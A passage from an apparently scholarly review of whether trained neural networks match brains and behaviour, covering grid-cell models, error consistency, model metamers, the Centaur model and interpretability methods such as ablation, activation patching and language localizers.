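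For a simple bump of width $s$, $\hat p(k) = e^{-s^2k^2/2}$. This is largest at $k = 0$, which is a flat pattern with no waves at all, so no lattice should form. If one subtracts a wider bump and gives both the same total volume,

$$\hat p(k) = e^{-s_1^2k^2/2} - e^{-s_2^2k^2/2}$$

This is zero for a flat pattern and close to zero for very short waves, with a peak in between. For widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, if we ignore the walls, the peak is at a wavelength of about 78 centimetres, which puts neighbouring points of a hexagonal lattice about 91 centimetres apart. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. If the bumps instead have equal *heights*, the wider one has four times the volume and the flat pattern dominates again.

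Without a penalty on negative activity, the waves can run in any direction. The penalty favours sets of three waves whose directions cancel out. If the wavelengths are equal, the crests of these waves must lie at 60 degrees to one another, and the waves add up to a hexagonal lattice. A very broad target favours waves so long that only a few fit into the box. These waves run parallel to the walls and combine into squares like those of Cueva and Wei.

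This derivation does not use velocity. Sorscher and colleagues also fitted a one-layer network to the same kind of place-cell target without giving it any movement to integrate, and it too formed hexagonal lattices. They accept that grid cells do not by themselves imply path integration.

### Why the networks still fitted the mice

If the networks' grids were so unlike real ones, their excellent fit to entorhinal recordings needs another explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that networks whose activity varies along more independent dimensions fit better because they give the regression more independent signals to combine. Among the architectures Nayebi's group had tested, those with higher-dimensional activity did fit the mouse recordings better, though Schaeffer's team called this weak evidence.

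Sorscher and colleagues ran a more damaging control. They predicted the firing maps of 778 rat neurons from random patterns that matched the neurons only in their average activity and the correlations in it. The random patterns and Banino's network both predicted the maps about as well as another animal's neurons did, while perfect hexagonal grids did worse. A near-perfect fit on this measure is therefore no evidence that a network has grid cells, let alone that it uses them as a rat does.

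### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher and his colleagues defended their choices as principled. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so forbidding negative activity makes a network more realistic. In their model, a target with a dip around its centre corresponds to grid cells that excite the place cells for the current position and inhibit the neighbouring ones. Their theory also specifies in advance which targets should give square, irregular or hexagonal patterns.

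They also published a direct reply in 2022, in which they treated the criticism as an accusation of "non-transparent fine-tuning" and argued that the theory already covered the failures. They presented grids that persisted when the target's width changed, and new code that produced lattices from simple bumps. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) describe this reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*.

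A theory that predicts where grids will *not* appear does gain some support when thousands of networks fail to form them there. Dorrell and Whittington add that needing particular settings does not rule a model out, since the brain could use those settings.

In their rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues said that fine-tuning had never been their complaint. They objected to a story in which grids result from path integration when the researchers had chosen an output format that produces them. They also tested the reply's evidence:

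- The reply had varied the target's width only between 11 and 13 centimetres. Between 8 and 20 centimetres the grids came and went, even in networks as large as those in the reply.
- The code for simple bumps used a more complex architecture and randomly switched off half the units in one layer during training, a technique called dropout. With much less dropout, a lower learning rate or a different optimiser, the lattices disappeared, while the networks tracked position as well as before. They had been square lattices anyway.
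- Inside the range where the theory predicts hexagonal lattices, networks trained on differences of Gaussian bumps formed them only occasionally.

The dropout result seems to show conclusively that the task does not require the lattice, because a network can lose its lattice and still do the task equally well.

Schaeffer's group has a fair point about presentation. The 2023 paper's highlights say that networks "trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells", without mentioning the target, though a short summary on the same page calls "center-surround outputs" essential.

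Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, used recordings of place cells to check whether the special target is realistic. The theory needs place cells that cover space evenly, but in 320 recording sessions their activity departed clearly from that pattern. This result is less conclusive because the benchmark was a perfectly regular artificial population, and any real population would differ from it. The theory also needs a dip in activity around each cell's preferred location, and its absence from voltage recordings inside individual place cells is stronger evidence against the theory. These results don't rule out a version in which the target is only the part of a place cell's input that comes from grid cells, but the team knew of no technique that could measure that part.

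### What path integration contributes

Path integration turned out to matter. Dorrell and Whittington compared the models and found that, without path integration, the special target still produces hexagonal cells, but their lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees relative to each other. Real modules do not show this pattern. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, so in these models the alignment comes from the task and was not written into the target.

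Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are a code for position that is precise, supports path integration and respects biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. A model produces several modules only if its training objective also stops rewarding it for separating two locations once their activity patterns are distinct enough. They know of only two models that produce several properly aligned modules as the best solution, their own and a self-supervised one from Schaeffer's group. Both models use this objective. Dorrell and Whittington are not neutral, since their own team proposed it, but members of both camps read drafts of their review.

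A self-supervised network has no position target. The one from Schaeffer's group learns from objectives such as keeping the activity patterns for different places distinct and making equal steps in space cause equal changes in activity. But the researchers chose these objectives knowing what grid cells are good at, so the questions about the position target also apply to the objectives.

Newer claims also don't rely on artificial place cells. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) reports the "spontaneous formation" of hexagonal patterns in a network that predicts its future sensory state, wording very similar to that used in 2018. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) obtains both grid and place cells in one network that predicts its next sensory observation from its movements and distorted earlier observations. Each unit in that network either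 only excites or only inhibits others, as neurons generally do. The paper also reports settings in which place cells dominate, which helps readers judge how general the result is.

Even a network with the right lattice may use it differently from the brain. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies in which standard recurrent networks could path-integrate without their grid cells. Band-like cells did the path integration by splitting the two-dimensional problem into one-dimensional ones, and the special target then turned their output into a grid. In the brain, the grid cells themselves seem to do the updating. Sorscher and colleagues had found that removing the most grid-like units from their network badly impaired its performance. But the network's output is read directly from those units, so removing them could damage the position output even if other units had calculated the position.

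### What a fair report of emergence contains

Readers need to know about every run, because a paper that accurately reports only the successful ones can mislead them. In one search over tuned bump heights, Schaeffer and colleagues found that only one of 1,086 runs produced grids matching those from the softmax target. Two other runs with the same settings but different random starting weights failed.

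Suppose 1% of settings produce a lattice for reasons that have nothing to do with the brain. A modeller who tries 300 independent settings then has a $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$ chance of getting at least one lattice. Finding one is therefore almost as probable under this rival explanation as under the claim of convergence, so it is very weak evidence for convergence.

A report should also give the range of settings over which the effect appears, and performance on the task across that range. Without the performance figures, nobody could have seen that dropout mattered for the lattice but not for path integration.

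The report should list the choices the modeller made after seeing the brain data and give any reason for each choice other than the result it produced. Sorscher and colleagues partly do this. They say that forbidding negative activity was one of two changes that made the network more realistic, and they credit an earlier model for the idea. That choice has an independent justification, since firing rates cannot be negative, but the independent justification for the shape of the target is much weaker.

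The model should also predict something that the modeller didn't use to choose its settings. The spacing of the lattice doesn't qualify, because the modeller sets it through the target. The activity of both Sorscher's network and real grid cells lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, but this match is unimpressive because any module of shifted copies of one lattice would produce a torus. Older models, which researchers wired by hand, have done better. They predicted that the relationships between pairs of grid cells would stay the same across environments and behavioural states, and experiments later confirmed this. To test a trained network similarly, a modeller could fix every setting using square rooms, then train the network in a trapezoidal room and check whether its lattice bends along the walls in the same way as real lattices do.

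## Comparing behaviour and errors

Behaviour is much easier to measure than brain activity, because researchers can show thousands of people the same images or questions they gave a network. However, equal accuracy is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. This network could be as accurate as a person without using any information about the animal itself. A less accurate network that relied on the animal's appearance would be a better model of human vision.

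A *behavioural signature* is more informative. It is a pattern of successes, errors or response times that one mechanism predicts and its rivals do not, such as the slowing of the machine that adds by counting up. Vision researchers have mostly looked for signatures in errors.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked whether two observers fail on the same images. They counted the observers as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. Accurate observers often agree by chance. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

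$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

*Error consistency* compares this with the observed agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$\kappa$ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two observers each classify 80 of 100 images correctly, and are either both right or both wrong on 80 of them. The agreement expected by chance is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, so $\kappa = (0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.375$. These observers both fail on 10 images, whereas equally accurate observers with independent errors would both fail on about 4.

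Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to images from an earlier study of *texture bias*, the tendency of image networks to classify objects by surface texture where people rely on shape. Each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a chair covered in dog fur. Ten people saw 1,280 of these images for a fifth of a second each and chose one of 16 categories for each.

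| Pair of observers | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S had a top score on Brain-Score, and its developers called it the best current model of the primate's object-recognition pathway. It has recurrent connections, as the brain does, and ResNet-50 does not, yet the two networks made nearly the same errors. CORnet-S's errors were also no more human-like than those of a network from 2012. Across sixteen standard networks, higher accuracy on ImageNet went with more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on these images or on line drawings.

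Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. They regard consistent errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. But if errors come from random lapses of attention, two observers with the same strategy will fail on different images. The error consistency of 0.331 between people is therefore a fairer standard for a network than 1.

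A gap in accuracy also limits κ. On the silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time on average and the networks 54%. Even if the networks had failed on every image that people got wrong, κ could not have exceeded about 0.56. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that such gaps explain at least part of the low consistency in earlier studies, although a limit of 0.56 could not by itself produce a κ of 0.07. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses another problem, small samples. With 160 images, two unrelated observers who are both 80% accurate will get a κ between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of experiments.

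For recent vision models, *LAION-C* (2025) reports a κ with people of between 0.15 and 0.45, and describes the behavioural differences as still quite large. That study used different images from those used in 2020, so the numbers do not show how much models have improved since then. The 2025 study of decision variables also measured κ, which was 0.13 between networks and monkeys' brains, 0.22 between monkeys, and 0.23 between different networks. Unlike in 2020, the networks were hardly more consistent with one another than the monkeys were.

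### Images on which models disagree

Two accurate models give the same answer to almost every ordinary image, so people's answers to those images can hardly favour either model. Golan and colleagues therefore generated *controversial stimuli*, images that two models classify differently. To make an image that model A sees as a 7 and model B sees as a 3, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase

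$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that model A assigns to the presence of a 7. The score is high only if both models are confident and disagree. If A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.9 to a 3 and 0.2 to a 7, the score is 0.8, which is above the team's threshold of 0.75. People then judge the image. They cannot agree with both models, so their judgement is evidence against at least one.

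In the first experiment, 30 people rated how probable each digit was in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Most of the nine models were *discriminative*, meaning they had learned only to assign labels to images. When the team designed images on which two of these models disagreed, the images usually looked meaningless to people, so both models were wrong. The best predictor of the ratings was a *generative* model, which learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the image. In a second experiment, with small photographs, seven models and 60 people, a hybrid of the two types did best. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

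Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition includes some generative inference. The evidence for this is mixed, because the discriminative models predicted people's responses to ordinary digits better than the generative model did. The correct model should best predict responses to both ordinary digits and the images synthesized to make the models disagree.

Choosing images well can help distinguish between models more than collecting extra judgements of ordinary images. In Avitan and Golan's simulations with randomly chosen photographs, the analysis identified the model that had generated the data less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six models' predictions of how different pairs of faces look. Layers of different models made similar predictions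 for random faces. The researchers also optimised faces to be controversial, meaning that the models' predictions for them would differ. For these faces, every layer's predictions differed clearly from those of all the other models, so people's judgements could distinguish between the models.

### Model metamers

Errors show where a network's distinctions differ from people's. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked instead for differences between images that a network is insensitive to. They recorded a network's activations at one stage in response to a photograph, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. The resulting image, called a *model metamer*, differs physically from the photograph but is equivalent to it for the network from that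 stage on. If people were insensitive to the same differences, they would recognise the same object in both images.

About 20 people in each experiment sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from the early stages of the ten standard vision networks, but were near chance with metamers from the last stages, which often looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as they had classified the photographs. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words showed the same pattern.

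Some of these networks had the highest scores at the time for predicting neural activity. An encoding model that uses a late stage of such a network must predict nearly the same brain response to a photograph of a dog and to its metamer, although a person sees a dog in one and noise in the other. Regression on natural photographs cannot reveal this mistake because they don't include the metamers. Across 26 vision networks, Brain-Score results were only weakly related to how well people recognised the metamers, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

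Feather and colleagues also tested several remedies. Training on images that reduce texture bias made no difference, nor did training without category labels. *Adversarial training*, in which a network learns to classify images correctly despite tiny changes designed to cause errors, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but those from late stages remained harder to recognise than natural images. Other networks also failed to recognise many of the metamers, which means that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

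People might have similar peculiarities, but nobody can check directly, because generating human metamers this way would require access to the brain's activations. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training reduces the peculiarities, so a recognition system does not need to have them. They add that passing the test proves little, since a model that copied its input unchanged would pass. The results show what high brain scores can miss, but they don't show how today's vision models perform, because the networks date from 2023 or earlier.

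### The demand for controlled experiments

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) that most comparisons never test why a model predicts well. In what they call prediction-based experiments, a model gets one score for predicting responses to images that differ in shape, colour, texture, size and other properties. In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one of these properties and compares the results. One dataset in Brain-Score came from a controlled experiment that showed objects as both photographs and line drawings to test the role of shape. Brain-Score averages over the two conditions, which removes the comparison.

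Bowers and colleagues claim that deep networks account for almost no findings from psychological research on vision. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post, describes the kind of experiment they want. In the experiment, a network appears to classify objects as well as people do. The researchers then swap the positions of an object's upper and lower parts. People change their classification, but the network does not, apparently because it learned the parts but not the relation between them. Overall accuracy on the original objects could not have shown this.

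Controlled comparisons are also useful when the network performs better than people. In *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025), networks read values from charts more accurately than people did, except in some tests on unfamiliar kinds of data. The type of chart affected people's errors more than the networks' errors, which suggests that people and networks read the charts differently.

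The journal published the article with commentaries. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) accepted the diagnosis and reported that the problem was getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate. They thought better training data and learning algorithms could fix it. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended the networks' breadth, arguing that a high-capacity model lets psychologists study the full range of human cognition while still studying individual phenomena.

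Other commentators, including developers of Brain-Score, complained that the critics dispute the leading models without offering alternatives. Psychological models of vision usually cannot identify an object in a photograph, as Bowers and colleagues acknowledge, so these models would fail Cao and Yamins's requirement that a model be runnable. Bowers and colleagues do not accept that every serious model must meet this requirement, and they deny wanting to abandon networks. Having no better alternative is a good reason to keep working with a model, but it does not make the model's mechanism more likely to match the brain's.

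### A research programme judged by its progress

Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023) offer a more ambitious defence in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*. They draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos to argue against judging the whole approach by the successes and failures of current networks. For Lakatos, a research programme has a *core* of assumptions that its members do not test directly, surrounded by a *belt* of hypotheses that they test and revise. For example, when planets strayed from the orbits that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. A programme is *progressive* if it keeps producing new predictions, some of which experiments confirm, and *degenerating* if it only repeats and patches old ideas. Newton's theory of gravity eventually gave way to general relativity, after problems had accumulated that astronomers could not solve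 while keeping his laws.

Doerig and colleagues call the approach *neuroconnectionism*. Its core is the claim that brain science needs complex models whose computations are spread over many units, and that artificial networks are a suitable language for stating them. The belt contains specific hypotheses about a network's architecture, training data, objective and learning rule. For example, a researcher who thinks recurrence matters for recognising objects can build networks with and without it and compare both with human behaviour and brain recordings. On this view, the failure of CORnet-S to make human-like errors counts against one hypothesis but not against the core.

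Doerig and colleagues judge the programme highly progressive, but several of them work within it. They also agree with Bowers more than it first appears. They criticise "computational opportunism", in which researchers take a network from engineering and fit it to brain data without a hypothesis about biology. They say this worked around 2014 but is no longer a valid strategy.

Their argument defends the use of networks in neuroscience, but not any particular match claim. The claim that some network recognises objects as people do belongs to the protective belt, where a failed prediction counts against it. A research programme can produce many false match claims and still be progressive, provided its members test and discard them.

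### Centaur

Centaur is a language model trained to match human behaviour in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices, and wrote each experiment out as text. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, adding new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number.

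Centaur predicted the next choice of people whose data it had not seen, given the instructions and the person's earlier choices. Each model's score is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for existing cognitive models, each built for one type of experiment. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

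Centaur also predicted behaviour on new material. After training on a task about spaceships, it could predict people's choices when the same task was about magic carpets. It also predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its training had included no logical reasoning. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to make it.

The evidence from the brain is weaker. Binz and colleagues predicted fMRI recordings of 94 people doing the spaceship task with other cover stories, and Centaur's activations gave consistently better predictions than Llama's. A conventional cognitive model did much worse, but it supplies the regression with only a few internal variables, whereas Centaur supplies thousands of activations. In a second test, with five people reading sentences, fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007 on average, and the improvement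 was not significant at any single layer.

Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur outside the range of its training data. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story in Science (2025), it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. They could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. Although Centaur had learned to predict people's responses from data that included digit-span experiments, it had not acquired the limit characteristic of human short-term memory.

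Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took information away from it instead. On the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best, they tried three changes:

- **No instructions.** They deleted the description of the task but kept the record of what the person saw and did.
- **Choices only.** They deleted everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed.
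- **Misleading instructions.** They replaced the description with an order always to answer "J".

Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only the key presses. Its predictions were significantly better with the original text, so it uses the context. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

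The test with misleading instructions is the least convincing of the three. Centaur is meant to predict what a person did, and the person in the record was plainly not pressing J every time, so ignoring the instruction to do so was the right way to predict the next choice. The result with key presses alone is more damaging. A model with no information about the task cannot be simulating how a person solves it, so beating the cognitive models on those two tasks was no evidence of a shared mechanism. People do tend to repeat and alternate their key presses, but a model can learn these habits without any account of memory or decision-making.

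Other critics think that no amount of fit would be enough. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a test based only on outputs would rate a cognitive system and a non-cognitive one as equivalent. *Not Even Wrong* adds that Centaur could in principle model any behavioural data, including data that no human produced. Binz and colleagues tested one case of this kind, using economic games. Centaur predicted people's strategies with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%, and human participants had shown a similar pattern. This shows that training tuned Centaur to people, but it does not show that the same training method would have failed on data from another source.

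Binz replies to the critics that researchers can use Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people, and to develop new theories. The original paper likewise presents Centaur as a step towards a theory of cognition and gives an example of how it could help. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the data much worse than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

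The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not. In all of them, people preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations lowered the score to 71.7, as good as Centaur's, and produced a model that a person can read and test. Centaur served here as an estimate of how predictable people's choices were, which it could provide even if it made its predictions in a completely different way from how people made their choices.

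## Intervening inside the network

Centaur's fit to human choices did not show how the model makes its predictions. To learn how any network produces its output, a researcher has to change something inside it and see how the output changes. Reading the activations is not enough, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

In the two-unit network, unit A separates animals from vehicles, and unit B separates objects facing left from objects facing right. If the next layer multiplied B's activation by zero, deleting B would not change any of the network's answers. But a *probe*, a small model that learns to predict some property from activations, could still use B to predict which way an object faces without error.

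*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) measured the gap between association and use in language models. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of learned features, and labelled each feature with the next token it was most strongly associated with. It then removed each feature's contribution and checked whether predictions of that token got worse by more than other predictions did. This happened for 45% of 405 strongly associated features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active but had different labels. Association was therefore evidence of use, but more than half of the strongly associated features failed the test.

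The ablation test also missed cases, so failing it is weaker evidence against use than it seems. A second intervention, which switched features on where they are normally silent, raised the share with support from at least one test to 70%. In one layer, removing directions chosen because they should affect a particular token usually damaged other predictions more than the prediction of that token.

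### Ablation, steering and patching

*Ablation* switches off part of a network, most simply by setting its activations to zero. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations are seldom zero, so this can push the network into a state that no input would produce, and its performance may collapse for that reason alone. If a unit normally varies between 5 and 7, setting it to 0 changes it far more than any sentence could. Replacing the activation with its average is less disruptive, though a combination of averages may also be a state the network never reaches.

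*Steering* adds a direction to the activations. If the output changes as expected, later layers respond to that direction, but this does not show that the network normally relies on it.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with one from another input, which avoids artificial values. A language model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". The researcher runs the model on both, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether "is" becomes more probable than "are". If it does, the component carries the subject's grammatical number in a form that the rest of the network uses.

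Removing a part can show that a task needs it, but not that the part is enough to do the task. Hanna and colleagues therefore look for *circuits*, small subnetworks that still perform a task when the researcher feeds everything outside them activations from a misleading input. They measure a circuit's success as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the intact model's score, $m_\emptyset$ its score when everything is corrupted, and $m_C$ its score when only the circuit is intact. Suppose a model's preference for the right verb is 0.8, falls to −0.6 under full corruption and recovers to 0.6 with the circuit alone. Then $F = 1.2/1.4 = 0.86$, just above the 0.85 that Hanna and colleagues required.

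### Swapping the state that holds a + b

These tools can also test whether a network implements a particular algorithm, using a framework called *causal abstraction*. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, an algorithm abstracts a network if the network's states can be mapped to values of the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects. An *interchange intervention* checks this using only values the network itself produces.

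Suppose a network has learned to compute $(a + b) \times c$. A researcher suspects that it first adds $a$ and $b$, holds the sum in a certain group of units, and then multiplies by $c$. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on $a=2$, $b=3$, $c=4$. It answers 20.
2. Run it on $a=5$, $b=1$, $c=7$. It answers 42. Save the activations of the suspected units.
3. Run the first input again, but overwrite those units with the saved activations.
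4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The sum is now 6 and $c$ is still 4, so the answer should be 24.

Other answers would be informative too.

| Answer after the swap | What the units probably hold |
|---|---|
| 24 | The sum $a+b$ |
| 20 | Nothing that the network uses here |
| 42 | The whole answer, or all three inputs |
| 32 | $a$ alone, since $(5+3) \times 4 = 32$ |
| 47 | $a \times c$, in a network that computes $ac + bc$, since $35 + 12 = 47$ |

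A network that computes $ac + bc$ gives the same answers as one that computes $(a + b)c$, so checking answers alone cannot distinguish them. Researchers can test for the sum by taking the activity of the units thought to hold it during a run on a second input and swapping it into a run on the first. One swap can mislead, so they use many pairs of inputs, and it helps to include pairs with equal sums. If the first input is $a=2$, $b=3$, $c=4$ and the second is $a=1$, $b=4$, $c=9$, both sums are 5, so the first answer should stay at 20 after the swap. If the units held only $a$, the answer would change to 16. The share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer is its *interchange intervention accuracy*.

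The sum may be spread over many units instead of having units of its own. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to search for such variables. The method rotates the activations onto new axes, swaps the values along some of these axes and rotates everything back. An optimiser adjusts the rotation so that the swaps give the algorithm's answers as often as possible. This finds structure that a search through individual units misses, but it also gives the researcher more freedom to find the structure she expects.

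### From one network to two

A researcher can test a claimed match between two networks by intervening in both. Suppose a matrix $W$ is meant to translate the states of network A into those of network B. The researcher changes A's state by $\delta$, adds $W\delta$ to B's state, and compares how the two outputs change. If $W$ translates the states correctly, the outputs should change in similar ways.

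The null-controls study did this with pairs of models from Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. It fitted $W$ on half of 240 stretches of text and scored it on the other half. It then made 480 small changes per pair, each at a single position in the text, and correlated the resulting shifts in the two models' predictions. It ran the same tests on the fitted map and on several deliberately broken maps. The table gives medians over four pairs of models. An $R^2$ below zero means the map predicts worse than always guessing the average.

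| Map | $R^2$ | CKA | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| The same map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Fitted on shuffled pairings | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

CKA compares the two tables of activations, and its formula does not include $W$. A random rotation can therefore destroy the proposed correspondence without changing the score, and more data would not help. Regression detected the rotation but still gave 0.65 to the map fitted on disjoint text, even though that map preserved only the general geometry of the activations and lost the content. When the study accepted any map with an $R^2$ or CKA above 0.5, 12 of 20 tests of broken maps passed. The intervention test rejected all 20 and accepted the fitted map in all four pairs.

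In a parallel experiment on protein models, the fitted map had an $R^2$ of only 0.47, but its effects still correlated almost perfectly. A map can evidently miss much of the variance and still capture the part that affects the output.

Interventions can also give misleading results. An earlier version of the study overwrote the activations at every position with one averaged state, which pushed both models towards the same common tokens. A control made of random tokens then scored 0.70, while the genuine pair scored 0.39. The fix was to compare how each change's effect differed from the average effect, and later to make smaller, local changes.

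The method also requires outputs that can be compared. The Pythia models share a vocabulary, but the test was undefined for a chemistry model with a different one. It would be even harder to apply to a brain, since nobody can add an arbitrary $\delta$ to a person's brain state and measure a matching change in output. The Pythia models also share a design, so a working map between them was likely from the start.

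### Language-selective units

Researchers have more often applied a method from neuroscience inside the network. Neuroscientists identify the brain's language network using an experiment called a *localizer*, in which people read sentences and strings of non-words in a scanner. They define the language network as the voxels that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran the same experiment on language models.

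They used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 equally long strings of non-words. For each unit they calculated a $t$-value, which is the difference between its average responses to the two sets relative to how much those responses vary. The units with the highest values, at most 1% of the total, became the model's "language network". In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, 1% is about 1,300 units.

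They then set these units to zero in ten models and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units, averaged over three random draws. The table shows average scores on three language benchmarks for three of the models.

| Model | Intact | 0.125% removed: language / random | 1% removed: language / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72.4 | 51.6 / 72.5 | 40.4 / 70.9 |
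| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 / 70.6 | 58.0 / 68.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.7 | 45.4 / 69.5 | 38.2 / 60.3 |

The random controls rule out the explanation that losing any 1% of units would do this much harm. The effect varies a good deal, though. The smaller lesion barely affected GPT2-XL, and random removal lowered Gemma 2B's score by nine points.

The selected units also resembled the brain's language areas in their responses to new material. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or to nonsense with normal grammar, and least to scrambled nonsense. They predicted brain recordings better than random units did when the regression used few units, but the advantage was no longer significant at 0.5% or 1% of units.

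People with damage confined to the brain's language areas lose much of their language but can often still do arithmetic and work out what other people believe. A model without its language units cannot do any task that arrives as text, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge. This difference is serious because neuroscientists need both the loss of language and the survival of other abilities to argue that language has its own network, and the lesion reproduces only the loss. Localizers picked out specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of ten models, and for theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, in only four.

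Hanna and colleagues doubt the language result too. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and rounding these off can ruin a model. If the localizer tends to select such outliers, zeroing them would ruin the model whatever their function, while zeroing a random sample would do less damage because it would contain few of them. The objection is weakened by the fact that multiplying a unit's activity by 20 leaves its $t$-value unchanged, so the localizer doesn't automatically favor large units. But outliers may happen to respond differently to sentences. Random controls cannot rule that out, but control units with equally large activations could.

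One study found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as verb agreement, and five tested its use, such as recalling a capital city. If one network handled linguistic form, the circuits for the first five tasks should share many connections. The median overlap between two of them was 0.15, hardly more than the 0.11 between a circuit for form and one for use. Yet circuits for form performed one another's tasks better than they performed the tasks about use. The models therefore look somewhat modular in what their circuits can do, but much less so in which parts the circuits contain.

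Later studies suggest the localizer works better for some abilities than for others. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models and found that removing units with low activation sometimes did more damage than removing the units the localizer had selected. Removing units selected by the mathematics localizer often impaired theory of mind more than removing those selected by the theory-of-mind localizer.

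The result was cleaner for grammar, at least with small lesions. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, located the units most responsive to 67 grammatical phenomena. Removing the top 0.5% of units reduced performance by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Removing 5% reduced it by 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for random units, so most of the specificity was lost. A paper that reported only one lesion size could have suggested either high or low specificity, depending on the size chosen.

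*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) concludes that which language can be localised in a model, and how cleanly, depends on how the importance of its units is measured. The study ranked units in 17 models by how much a small change to each would affect the model's loss. Removing the units this method selected for Chinese impaired the model's Chinese more than its English in every case. Ranking units by how strongly they fired gave different results.

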